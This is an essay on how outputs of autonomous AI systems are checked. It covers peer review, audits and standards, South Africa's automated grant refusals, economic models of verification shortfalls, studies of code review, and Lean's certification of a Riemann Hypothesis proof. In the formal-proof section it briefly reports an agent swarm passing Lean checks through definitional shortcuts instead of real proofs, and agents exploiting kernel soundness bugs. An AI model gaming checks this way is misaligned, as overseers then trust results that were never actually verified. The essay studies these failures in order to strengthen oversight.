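# Institutions for checking the analysis and decisions of autonomous AI systems

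## What needs checking, and who checks such things today

AI systems now write research papers, proofs, forecasts and software, and make or influence decisions about loans, medical treatment and welfare payments. Checking that work means finding out whether a particular output is correct, how often outputs of that kind are wrong, and who is accountable for the mistakes. Journals, auditors, certifiers and courts have long checked people's work this way, but it is less clear how far their methods apply to work that no person did step by step. Two cases, one from research and one from a welfare agency, illustrate what the checking would have to cover.

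The AI Scientist is a system that attempts a whole machine-learning study, from the idea through the experiments to the manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, but the system's developers then withdrew it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) explains that they had decided beforehand to withdraw every machine-written submission, whatever the reviewers thought, because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

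The manuscript's acceptance shows only that a few reviewers thought it good enough for a workshop. To find out whether its finding is right, somebody would have to read the code, rerun the experiments and try the result on other data. On who answers for a wrong finding, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that responsibility, along with the credit, will at first fall on the person, group or company that created the system, but this is a guess about custom rather than an enforceable rule.

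The other case comes from South Africa, where the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without means. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks them automatically against government databases and bank records. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that SASSA refused the grant to Mmasengwe Seitheiso, a 52-year-old unemployed former municipal worker, on the grounds that she had another source of income. She believes this happened because a friend in another town had used her account to send money to his children, who had no bank accounts of their own.

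The refusal message "Alternative income source identified" means that more cash came into the applicant's account than the income threshold allowed, according to SASSA's explanation, reproduced in SAPeople's *SRD grant*. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count, even a loan or money received for someone else.

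Whether such a refusal is right depends on the standard used to judge it. If the deposit was real and above the threshold, the software did what the agency had set it to do. The threshold was R350 until July 2022 and R624 from August, so R500 passing through an account would have led to a refusal in July but not in August. In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that "income" in the grant regulations means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and that the government was wrong to include money an applicant holds for others. On that reading, a refusal could follow the agency's rule exactly and still be unlawful. The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case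 in August 2026 and that the social development department was still waiting for the judgment three months later.

The regulations gave people who were refused 90 days to appeal to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. They also barred anyone who appealed from submitting evidence that SASSA had not received with the original application, and Twala noted that the online form left no room for extra information. Someone in Seitheiso's position therefore had no obvious way to explain the friend's money. The government conceded in court that the appeal needed widening, though the National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant of this size.

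There is also no agreed count of the mistakes. The two organisations that sued, a think tank and a grant recipients' movement, supplied all the figures below. They gave the High Court a 2021 research estimate that SASSA was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That is 35% of eligible people, but possibly almost all of the rejections at the time. At the appeal, they cited a 33% database error rate and said that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

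### Claims, decisions and verification

*Autonomous cognition* is analysis or decision-making that an AI system does without a person working through each step. SASSA's check compares deposits with a threshold, which hardly needs AI, so it is either a very simple case or just outside the definition. The same questions arise if a language model reads the bank statement instead.

An *output* is a finished product of such work, either a claim or a decision. A *claim* puts something forward as true, such as a proof, a report, a forecast or a diagnosis. A *decision* does something to somebody, as when a bank's software refuses a loan or an agency's software stops a benefit. *Verification* means finding out whether a given output is correct or meets a stated requirement. The two can differ, as in the grant case, which depended on a requirement that the software could meet even though its answer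 was, in the High Court's view, wrong.

Claims and decisions need different treatment mainly because of time. A manuscript can wait months for review and do little harm as long as nobody relies on it. But a person who is refused a grant has no money from it that month, and winning an appeal half a year later doesn't undo her going without food. So people can usually check a claim before using it, but somebody has to check a decision very quickly before it takes effect or give the person affected a workable way to get it reversed.

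Analysis and decisions are hard to separate, because an analysis turns into a decision once someone acts on it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for closer review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff make every decision on the claims it picks (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*), so formally the model only recommends. But the claimants still go through a review, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. For the other claimants, the selection was itself a small decision that placed a burden on them, and an appeal against the final ruling would not address that burden.

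### The output, the system and the organisation

A checker can examine an AI system's output, the system itself, or the organisation responsible for it. People easily confuse these, and a good result on one is only weak evidence about the others.

The accepted workshop paper is only one output, even if its finding is sound. The AI Scientist's developers concede that the system has trouble with consistency, and anyone judging it would want to know how many manuscripts it had written and how the rest turned out.

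The inference fails in the other direction too. In March 2023 about 14 million people applied for the South African grant, and SASSA approved 8.3 million. Suppose an evaluator had tested the checking software and found it right 99% of the time. That would be a good result for the system, but 140,000 people would still have received a wrong answer, and the evaluation would not help any of them show that theirs was wrong.

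Even if the software had read every bank record correctly, the organisation's own rules would still have barred new evidence on appeal and allowed applications only online. Fasken's *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) lists both rules among the things the High Court struck down, along with the definition of income and the database checks. Conversely, a conscientious organisation with thorough paperwork and a generous appeals process may be running a poor model.

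*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between governance, security and model audits of advanced AI. Governance audits cover matters such as a company's quality and risk management, and security audits cover its cyber and physical protection, so both examine the organisation. Model audits examine the system through benchmarks, adversarial tests and studies of its wider effects. The paper has no category for checking a single output, which is reasonable because its subject is the oversight of companies that develop advanced models. As a result, though, a company could pass every audit on the list without anyone having looked at a case like Seitheiso's.

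### Three regimes that already exist

*Peer review* is the judgement of a piece of research by other specialists, before or after publication. An editor or conference chair sends the manuscript, sometimes with its data and code, to a few people who work on similar problems. They read it, usually without pay, and comment on the method, reasoning and novelty. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions, and passes on the comments for the author to use. Acceptance does not guarantee that the result is true, because reviewers seldom repeat an experiment and mostly take the author's word that the measurements happened as described. They also judge one claim at a time, so acceptance is not a judgement of the laboratory or its next paper.

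An *audit* is an examination of evidence by an outside party against stated criteria, ending in a signed opinion. In a financial audit, a company's management prepares the annual accounts and gives them to an outside accounting firm, along with access to the books and staff. The firm tests a selection of transactions against accounting rules, then signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture in all the respects that would matter to a reader. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara calls the examination audit and the formal conclusion assurance. She points to an international standard, ISAE 3000, under which accountants already give such conclusions on matters other than past financial results. They do so at either a "reasonable" level, comparable to a financial audit, or a shallower "limited" one. Even the higher level does not provide certainty, because the auditor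 has not looked at every entry, and a clean opinion does not guarantee that the company is well run or will survive the year.

Standards bodies work further from the individual case. A *standard* is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements for a product, process or auditor. *Certification* is a third party's statement that something meets a standard, and *accreditation* is an official finding that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. Committees of experts draw on their own knowledge to write standards, and their interests also influence the result. Certifiers rely on a firm's documents, test results and site visits. For AI, the central standards so far include ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, on how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, on the bodies that audit and certify those organisations.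 American telecommunications has a mature system of this type, in which Stein and colleagues found that private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices, while public bodies judge only the auditors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. A certificate does not guarantee that the committee chose the right requirements or that everything the certified firm makes is good. For example, a company can manage its AI exactly as ISO/IEC 42001 requires and still have a model that misreads a bank statement.

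### Where machine output strains them

All of these regimes ration the attention of trained people. They developed when producing something worth checking also took trained people, but that is changing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a critique of automated research, observes that generating a paper is becoming easier than establishing whether it adds reliable knowledge. The resulting shortage of checking capacity affects decisions as much as papers.

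AI systems also write fluently when they are wrong. A careless human author often leaves traces, such as a muddled paragraph or a table that does not add up, so readers have learned to treat polish as rough evidence of care, but polish now takes almost no effort. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that automated reviewers may reward an unsound paper because its presentation resembles rigorous work, and mark down an uncertain proposal with more scientific promise. Human readers can make the same mistake, and an auditor faces a similar problem when explanations are tidy and plausible but wrong.

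One AI system can produce millions of outputs and repeat the same fault across them. A clerk who misunderstands the word "income" gets only her own files wrong, but SASSA applied one reading of the word to every applicant in the country. Peer reviewers can miss this kind of fault because they assess papers one at a time, and a flaw that runs through a thousand papers from the same model may look minor in each. However, whoever finds the fault can correct all later outputs at once, which nobody can do with a thousand clerks.

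Finally, a model can't be questioned or punished as a human author can. A reviewer can ask a scientist why she dropped three data points, and an auditor can question the bookkeeper. A language model will also produce an answer when asked for its reasons, but that answer is a new piece of text and need not match the process that led to the original output. Punishing a model is harder still, because it has no career to lose. Researchers fear a retraction and accountants fear losing their licence, and much of the value of those threats is that they make people careful beforehand. With a model, any such pressure has to fall on people and organisations. In the South African case, the obvious ones to sue were the Minister of Social Development and SASSA. With a machine-written finding, the company that built the model, the laboratory that ran it and the person who submitted the paper may be three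 different parties, each with some grounds for blaming another.

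## Why checking falls behind production

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of the shortage of checking capacity. The model is fairly small, although the paper's language is dramatic, with talk of a successor species and a "Hollow Economy".

### The cost of making and the cost of checking

The model compares two costs for every task in an economy. The authors line up the tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simple version, having a machine do task *i* costs

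c_A(i) = i / K

where K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. As K grows, every task gets cheaper to automate. Having a person check the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the wage, t(i) is the time before anyone can tell whether the output was right, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. The wait is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for a venture-capital investment. The authors count the wait as a cost even if the reading takes ten minutes, because the checker is on the hook until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost because an old hand can often see how something will turn out.

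A machine is worth using when its cost, c_A, is below the wage. A check is affordable when its cost, c_H, is below B, the most that anyone will pay for it. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can do for less than the wage minus the share that people can afford to check. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

The gap can mislead. Suppose machines can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only half of the machines' tasks are among the checkable ones. The gap is then zero, although nobody can afford to check half of what the machines do. The authors acknowledge this, and say that the danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. That is one of four zones in the model:

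| | Check is affordable | Check is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Machine is not cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power increases the number of tasks machines can do, but not the number people can check. With enough of it, machines do every task, and the verifiable share is whatever people have the resources to check.

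This result depends mostly on K appearing in the first formula and not in the second. If AI does the checking, the cost of checking also falls as computing power grows, and the gap closes in the model. The authors keep their conclusion by assuming that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, which they represent with a penalty "much greater than one". They don't estimate this penalty, so their conclusion depends on how often two AI systems miss the same errors, which is still an open empirical question.

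Other assumptions also matter. The core model takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, but a firm harmed by unchecked errors would presumably raise its budget. The model also assumes that firms use a machine whenever it is cheaper than a person, even if no one can check the result. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, as the authors think it might, more experienced checkers make checking more expensive, which reverses the effect in the simple formula.

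The model's definition of checking is also a problem. Once software can do a check, such as running a program against a set of tests, that work counts as ordinary production under the model. The checking that remains is scarce human work more or less by definition. I would therefore treat the model as a good account of how a gap could open, but not as evidence of how wide it is.

### Two small calculations

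The verifiable share describes kinds of task. Someone running a review team has a more practical question, which is how many of this week's outputs anybody will look at:

verified share = reviewer hours / (hours per check × outputs)

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour on each check can check 80 outputs a week. If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs in that week, the reviewer can check 8% of them. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half reviewers. If the system produces 2,000 outputs the following week, the share checked drops to 4%, and halving the time per check only brings it back to 8%.

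Leaving 92% unchecked may be fine, depending on what the mistakes cost. A check is worth doing when the probability of an error times the loss from it exceeds the cost of the check. If 2% of outputs are wrong and each error does $5,000 of damage, a check that reliably catches errors is worth $100 per output, so it is worth doing at $60.

If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest, the check saves the firm $30 and costs it $60, so the firm skips it. Over 1,000 outputs, the firm saves $60,000 on checks and pays $30,000 for its share of the errors, while other people lose $70,000. The firm gains $30,000, but the net loss to everyone, including the firm, is $40,000.

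Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the one in this example is a small instance of the paper's central market failure. Catalini and colleagues measure it across the economy by multiplying the amount of machine labour, the share that nobody verifies, and the degree to which the machines have drifted from what people wanted. They add that each firm also checks too little because checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms use without paying for them. The firm in the example would start checking if it bore at least 60% of the loss, which is the basic case for liability.

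The same calculation can also justify checking less. If the error rate falls to 1%, the check is worth $50 and isn't worth $60 to anybody. The same is true at a 2% error rate if the check catches only half the errors. So checking a smaller share of the work isn't necessarily bad, but someone has to know the error rate to judge whether it is, and that requires checking at least a sample.

### Unchecked use or paralysis

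Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can't afford to check to go ahead anyway. Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, expects people in the same position to stop acting. In Orban's model, someone receives a claim that is genuine with probability p. Acting on a genuine claim brings a benefit U, acting on a false one brings a loss L, and checking costs C. The options are then worth:

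- acting without a check: pU − (1 − p)L
- checking first: pU − C
- waiting: 0

Waiting is best when the cost of the check and the expected loss from being fooled both exceed the expected benefit pU. Orban calls this the Freezing Equilibrium and thinks it becomes more likely as AI output outpaces checking, because p falls. In a hypothetical example, an environmental agency used to get 200 permit applications a year and spend about 40 analyst-hours verifying each. Consultants using AI now send it 2,000, which would take 80,000 hours to verify instead of 8,000. The analysts can't tell careful applications from made-up ones without a full review, and a bad approval could end a career, so they put off deciding.

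Both predictions can hold for the same firm, depending on how much of the loss it bears and what checking costs. Suppose each good output is worth $80 to the firm from the previous example, so that pU is about $78. If the firm bears 30% of the loss, it makes about $48 per output by acting without checking and $18 by checking, so it doesn't check. If it bears the whole loss, acting without checking loses about $22, so it checks. If the cost of a check then rises to $90, checking loses money too, and the firm waits. Paralysis is therefore most likely where the person deciding is held responsible for a wrong approval and gains little from a right one, as with a permit officer. Unchecked use is more likely where the decision-maker keeps the gains but bears only part of the losses.

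The best evidence so far comes from software. Programmers usually change shared code by opening a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

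Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase.

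Reviewing did not keep pace:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number that people commented on still rose by roughly two-thirds. But for every 100 pull requests in the early period, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

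Something like Orban's paralysis appeared for a while. During 2025 the queue slowed until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge. That figure then fell, but only because more work skipped human review. For pull requests that a person commented on, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

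It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the company had been reviewing too much. But these measures only capture faults that are noticed quickly, whereas Catalini and colleagues worry about faults that stay hidden for years. The data also come from a single company that was keen on AI and did not cap spending on its main tools. The review figures are simple trends, without the before-and-after comparison that supports the output estimate.

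A broader sample shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady throughout. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so some of the difference comes from who these people are.

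*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code developers produce with AI tools. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

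The study attributes the shrinkage to stages that still need people, such as reviewing and launching. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code and human effort had equal weight at some stage, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only about 26%. However, the study doesn't measure review directly, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

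For software, the evidence favours Catalini and colleagues' account of what people do. Human review became a bottleneck, but work continued and more of it went through without a person checking it. Whether this causes the hidden damage they predict is still unknown. Orban's prediction hasn't had a fair test, because a software company gains from shipping and can usually undo a mistake, while a permit agency may not gain from issuing permits or be able to undo a mistake.

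### When approval itself is cheap

At the company in the study by He and colleagues, about half of pull requests got a silent approval, meaning a person approved them without writing anything. That share barely changed, but because the number of pull requests was rising, the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Every silent approval counts as a human review. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to object to, and others may have just clicked the button.

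In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) addresses a more general version of this problem. Lovén argues that judgement that looks competent is now abundant, because AI can rank job applicants, write peer reviews and certify compliance reports at almost no cost. This reverses a common view among economists that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgement scarce. It also means that people can no longer infer much from the fact that a judgement looks competent.

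On this account, four other things become scarce. *Verified signal* is evidence that someone has actually tested or reproduced a claim. *Authentic provenance* is a reliable record of which model, data, instructions and human decisions went into an output. *Legitimacy* is the social authority to have a judgement accepted. An institution builds it up when its judgements prove right and uses it up when it issues reviews or rulings that no human verified. *Integration capacity* is how much delegated machine judgement a community will tolerate before it stops treating the institution as an authority. Lovén suggests measuring this tolerance by how often people dissent and how many choose a human-only track when they can.

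The essay is an opinion piece without data. Verified signal and provenance fit easily into Catalini and colleagues' model, since good records make checking less work, but legitimacy and tolerance don't, because in that model an output is useful as soon as someone has verified it. The South African grant is a reason to take legitimacy and tolerance seriously, because the Treasury's confidence in the bank check did not stop a recipients' movement from challenging it in court.

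### Does AI make checking cheaper too?

AI already helps some programmers review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers who nearly all had experience with AI review, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention. But the tools also create work, since 89% checked whether AI-written comments were valid. The interviews suggest that the rising volume of code pushes people towards AI review, so its wider use doesn't show that checking has caught up with production.

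How much AI can help with checking depends on why the check takes so much work. If a mechanical test exists, as for a formal proof or a program with a precise specification, the work of checking can fall along with the work of production. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification". They include predicted protein structures, which seem to me a weaker example because confirming one may take laboratory work. AI also helps when all the evidence is in documents that are slow to read, such as a long contract, provided the reader can trust the summary.

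Computing helps much less when the deciding fact is outside the record being checked. No amount of computing applied to Mmasengwe Seitheiso's bank record would have shown whom the money was for, so somebody had to ask her. Computing also can't do much about facts that don't exist yet. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that reached patients before anyone had verified its long-term effects. An AI system may predict such an effect, but the prediction also has to be checked.

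Many outputs are easy to check in some respects and hard to check in others. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers in the cases tested, but not whether it will be hard to maintain or whether it is useful to anyone.

Even where checking gets faster, output may grow at the same rate. If AI cuts the half-hour check to five minutes, the reviewer from the first calculation can check 480 outputs a week, and the verified share rises from 8% to 48%. If the same technology also produces six times as many outputs, the share falls back to 8%.

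### Where the next checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. In their model, people gain experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it at a constant rate d. In the long run this gives

S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

If AI does half of the routine work and nothing replaces that work as a source of experience, people who had no simulated practice end up with half the experience, and every check costs twice as much. This has been called the "Missing Junior Loop".

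The equation leaves out anything people learn from checking. A junior lawyer who spends a year finding mistakes in machine-drafted contracts presumably learns something about contracts, though perhaps less than she would by drafting them. If people do learn from checking, experience would decline more slowly than the model implies.

Some evidence suggests that beginners are getting less practice, which is the first step of the argument. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaces the work instead of assisting with it. Research on robotic surgery found that trainees had to pick up essential skills unofficially. Neither finding shows that there will be fewer competent checkers in ten years, and it is too early for anyone to have measured that. At the company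 that He and colleagues studied, the number of people reviewing code grew by half, but that count doesn't measure how well they reviewed it.

As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues propose more simulated practice with AI-generated exercises. They concede that this has a limit, because a machine can learn to do any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

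## Outputs that a computer can check: formal proofs

Software can do all the checking for one kind of output, a mathematical proof written in the language of a *proof assistant*. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof. In November 2026, mathematicians used one to confirm a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, although the proof was 17 million lines of code long and no person had read it.

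### How a proof assistant works

A user gives the proof assistant a statement and a proof, both in a formal language in which every symbol has one fixed meaning. For example, the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes "if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k." The proof sets k = m + n and uses the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The software confirms that the rule exists, that it applies to these terms, and that it gives the equation to be proved. A long proof consists of many such steps, and the software checks each one in the same way.

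In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what the user typed, including shortcuts, into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then accepts or rejects each step according to fixed axioms and rules. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, which people can feasibly audit, and the code around it at millions of lines. That larger part doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Most users also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

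The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds, so readers need to trust the kernel and the statement rather than the author. In the chip-design project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no person reviews any proof. The human reviewer checks only whether the proof passed and whether the statement is the intended one.

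Mathematicians were using computers to check proofs before AI could write them. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, twelve referees worked on it for four years and ended up "99% sure". Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem of his that he still had doubts about. According to a presentation by Lean's developers (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

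The obstacle to checking proofs by computer was the labour of translating them into a formal language, which is called *formalisation*. The mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's 2025 article *Beweisprüfer und KI* that translating a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks. AI systems now do this translation, and they can also write proofs in the formal language Lean from the start.

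### Certifying the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and many published theorems have been proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis is true.

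Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model on 6 October 2026. On 20 November he published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He chose the general approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint (2026). There was no ordinary paper, and reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

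The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November. It applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Buzzard published the criteria on his Xena Project blog on 12 November, a few days before Alpöge reached his proof, so they were not tailored to it.

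The formal statement must be correct, because the kernel accepts any valid proof, even if the statement it proves isn't the one intended. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7" is true only because there are no such primes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one swarm of AI agents in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. It also cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in sets of Lean test problems, including conditions that nothing can meet.

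Alpöge avoided most of this danger by proving a statement he hadn't written. Mathlib contained a one-line definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted. That line depends on other definitions, such as the zeta function's, and an error in one of them would change its meaning. Head Topics reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT therefore also tested whether the proof led to other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

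**The library compiles.** Lean processes every file without an error, so no files are missing and no step fails Lean's check. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Compiling it took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

A library can compile without fully proving its theorems. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an author skip a step with only a warning, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that bypassed the warning too. An author can also add an axiom, which in the worst case could be the hypothesis being proved. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and Alpöge's proof used only the three standard ones.

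**The code proves that exact statement.** An author or an AI system could define an easier problem somewhere in the 17 million lines and give it the famous name. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the two matched. A reader can therefore learn what he proved from the short file alone.

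**The proof is valid.** The proof could still have passed because of a fault in Lean, so the communities exported it as raw data and ran several checkers on it, some written by third parties in other programming languages. The checkers took far less time than compiling had. Head Topics reports that nanoda took just under 28 minutes and con-leche just over three.

The export was also meant to protect the check from malicious code. Compiling a Lean file can run code that its author wrote, and that code could in principle interfere with the check. The exported file contains nothing to run.

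The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Sutherland was repeating that check himself, and his run had not finished by 22 November, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). His completed checks had found no errors.

### What still has to be trusted

Lean's developers promise on its home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". That claim was hard to defend in 2026, when AI systems turned out to be good at finding *soundness bugs*, faults that let a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug can be enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more that OpenAI had reported, and an OpenAI agent had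 turned one of them into two separate ways of proving a contradiction.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemical preprint, cites these bugs as evidence that formal checking is a dead end. It reports that the kernel accepted invalid AI-written proofs, including a widely publicised disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer who created con-leche, agrees that there was a spike of bugs, but writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit one without being explicitly told to. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't help a checker much, because a false proof does the same damage if a person asked for it.

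The preprint also lists what a user has to trust besides the kernel: the compiler that built it, the operating system, and the layer that turns an AI model's output into Lean code. The last doesn't belong on the list, because if that layer garbles a proof, the resulting code either fails the check or proves some other statement, and the comparison tools would catch the second case. Users do have to trust the compiler and operating system, but they can reduce the risk by running checkers written in different languages on different machines, since the same fault is unlikely to affect them all. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection that the Lean developers encourage people to add to.

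More checkers don't help if the flaw is in Lean's logic, because they all implement the same logic. Breitner therefore thought the real fix was a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. In July 2026, he began building one with Claude. It was designed to justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, instead comes with a single general proof about the checker, and was only just ready when Alpöge published. The joint statement relies on con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, to answer doubts about Lean's logic.

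Even that proof holds only relative to set theory, so it gives no reassurance to anyone who thinks set theory contains a hidden contradiction, though few mathematicians do. A Lean certificate shows that a statement follows from Lean's axioms, and the statement is true if those axioms prove only true things. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that for statements that a single counterexample would refute, the axioms only have to be free of contradiction, which is a weaker condition. If a counterexample existed, Lean could confirm it by calculation, and its axioms would then prove both the statement and its negation. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this type.

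The remaining risk is very small. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", Xataka reports. On the day of the announcement, before the checks were in, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already "98 or 99 percent certain", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The Kepler referees were about that certain after four years.

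### Correct but not yet understood

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems it named in 2000. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* adds that only people can receive the money and that the rules don't explicitly cover work done with AI. In December the institute had still not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

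A two-year wait gives specialists time to find mistakes, and in this case the checkers did most of that checking in a day. But general acceptance usually also means that specialists have followed the argument and can explain why it works, and a checker doesn't provide that understanding. Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands it. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't consider the proof mathematics at all and compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter.

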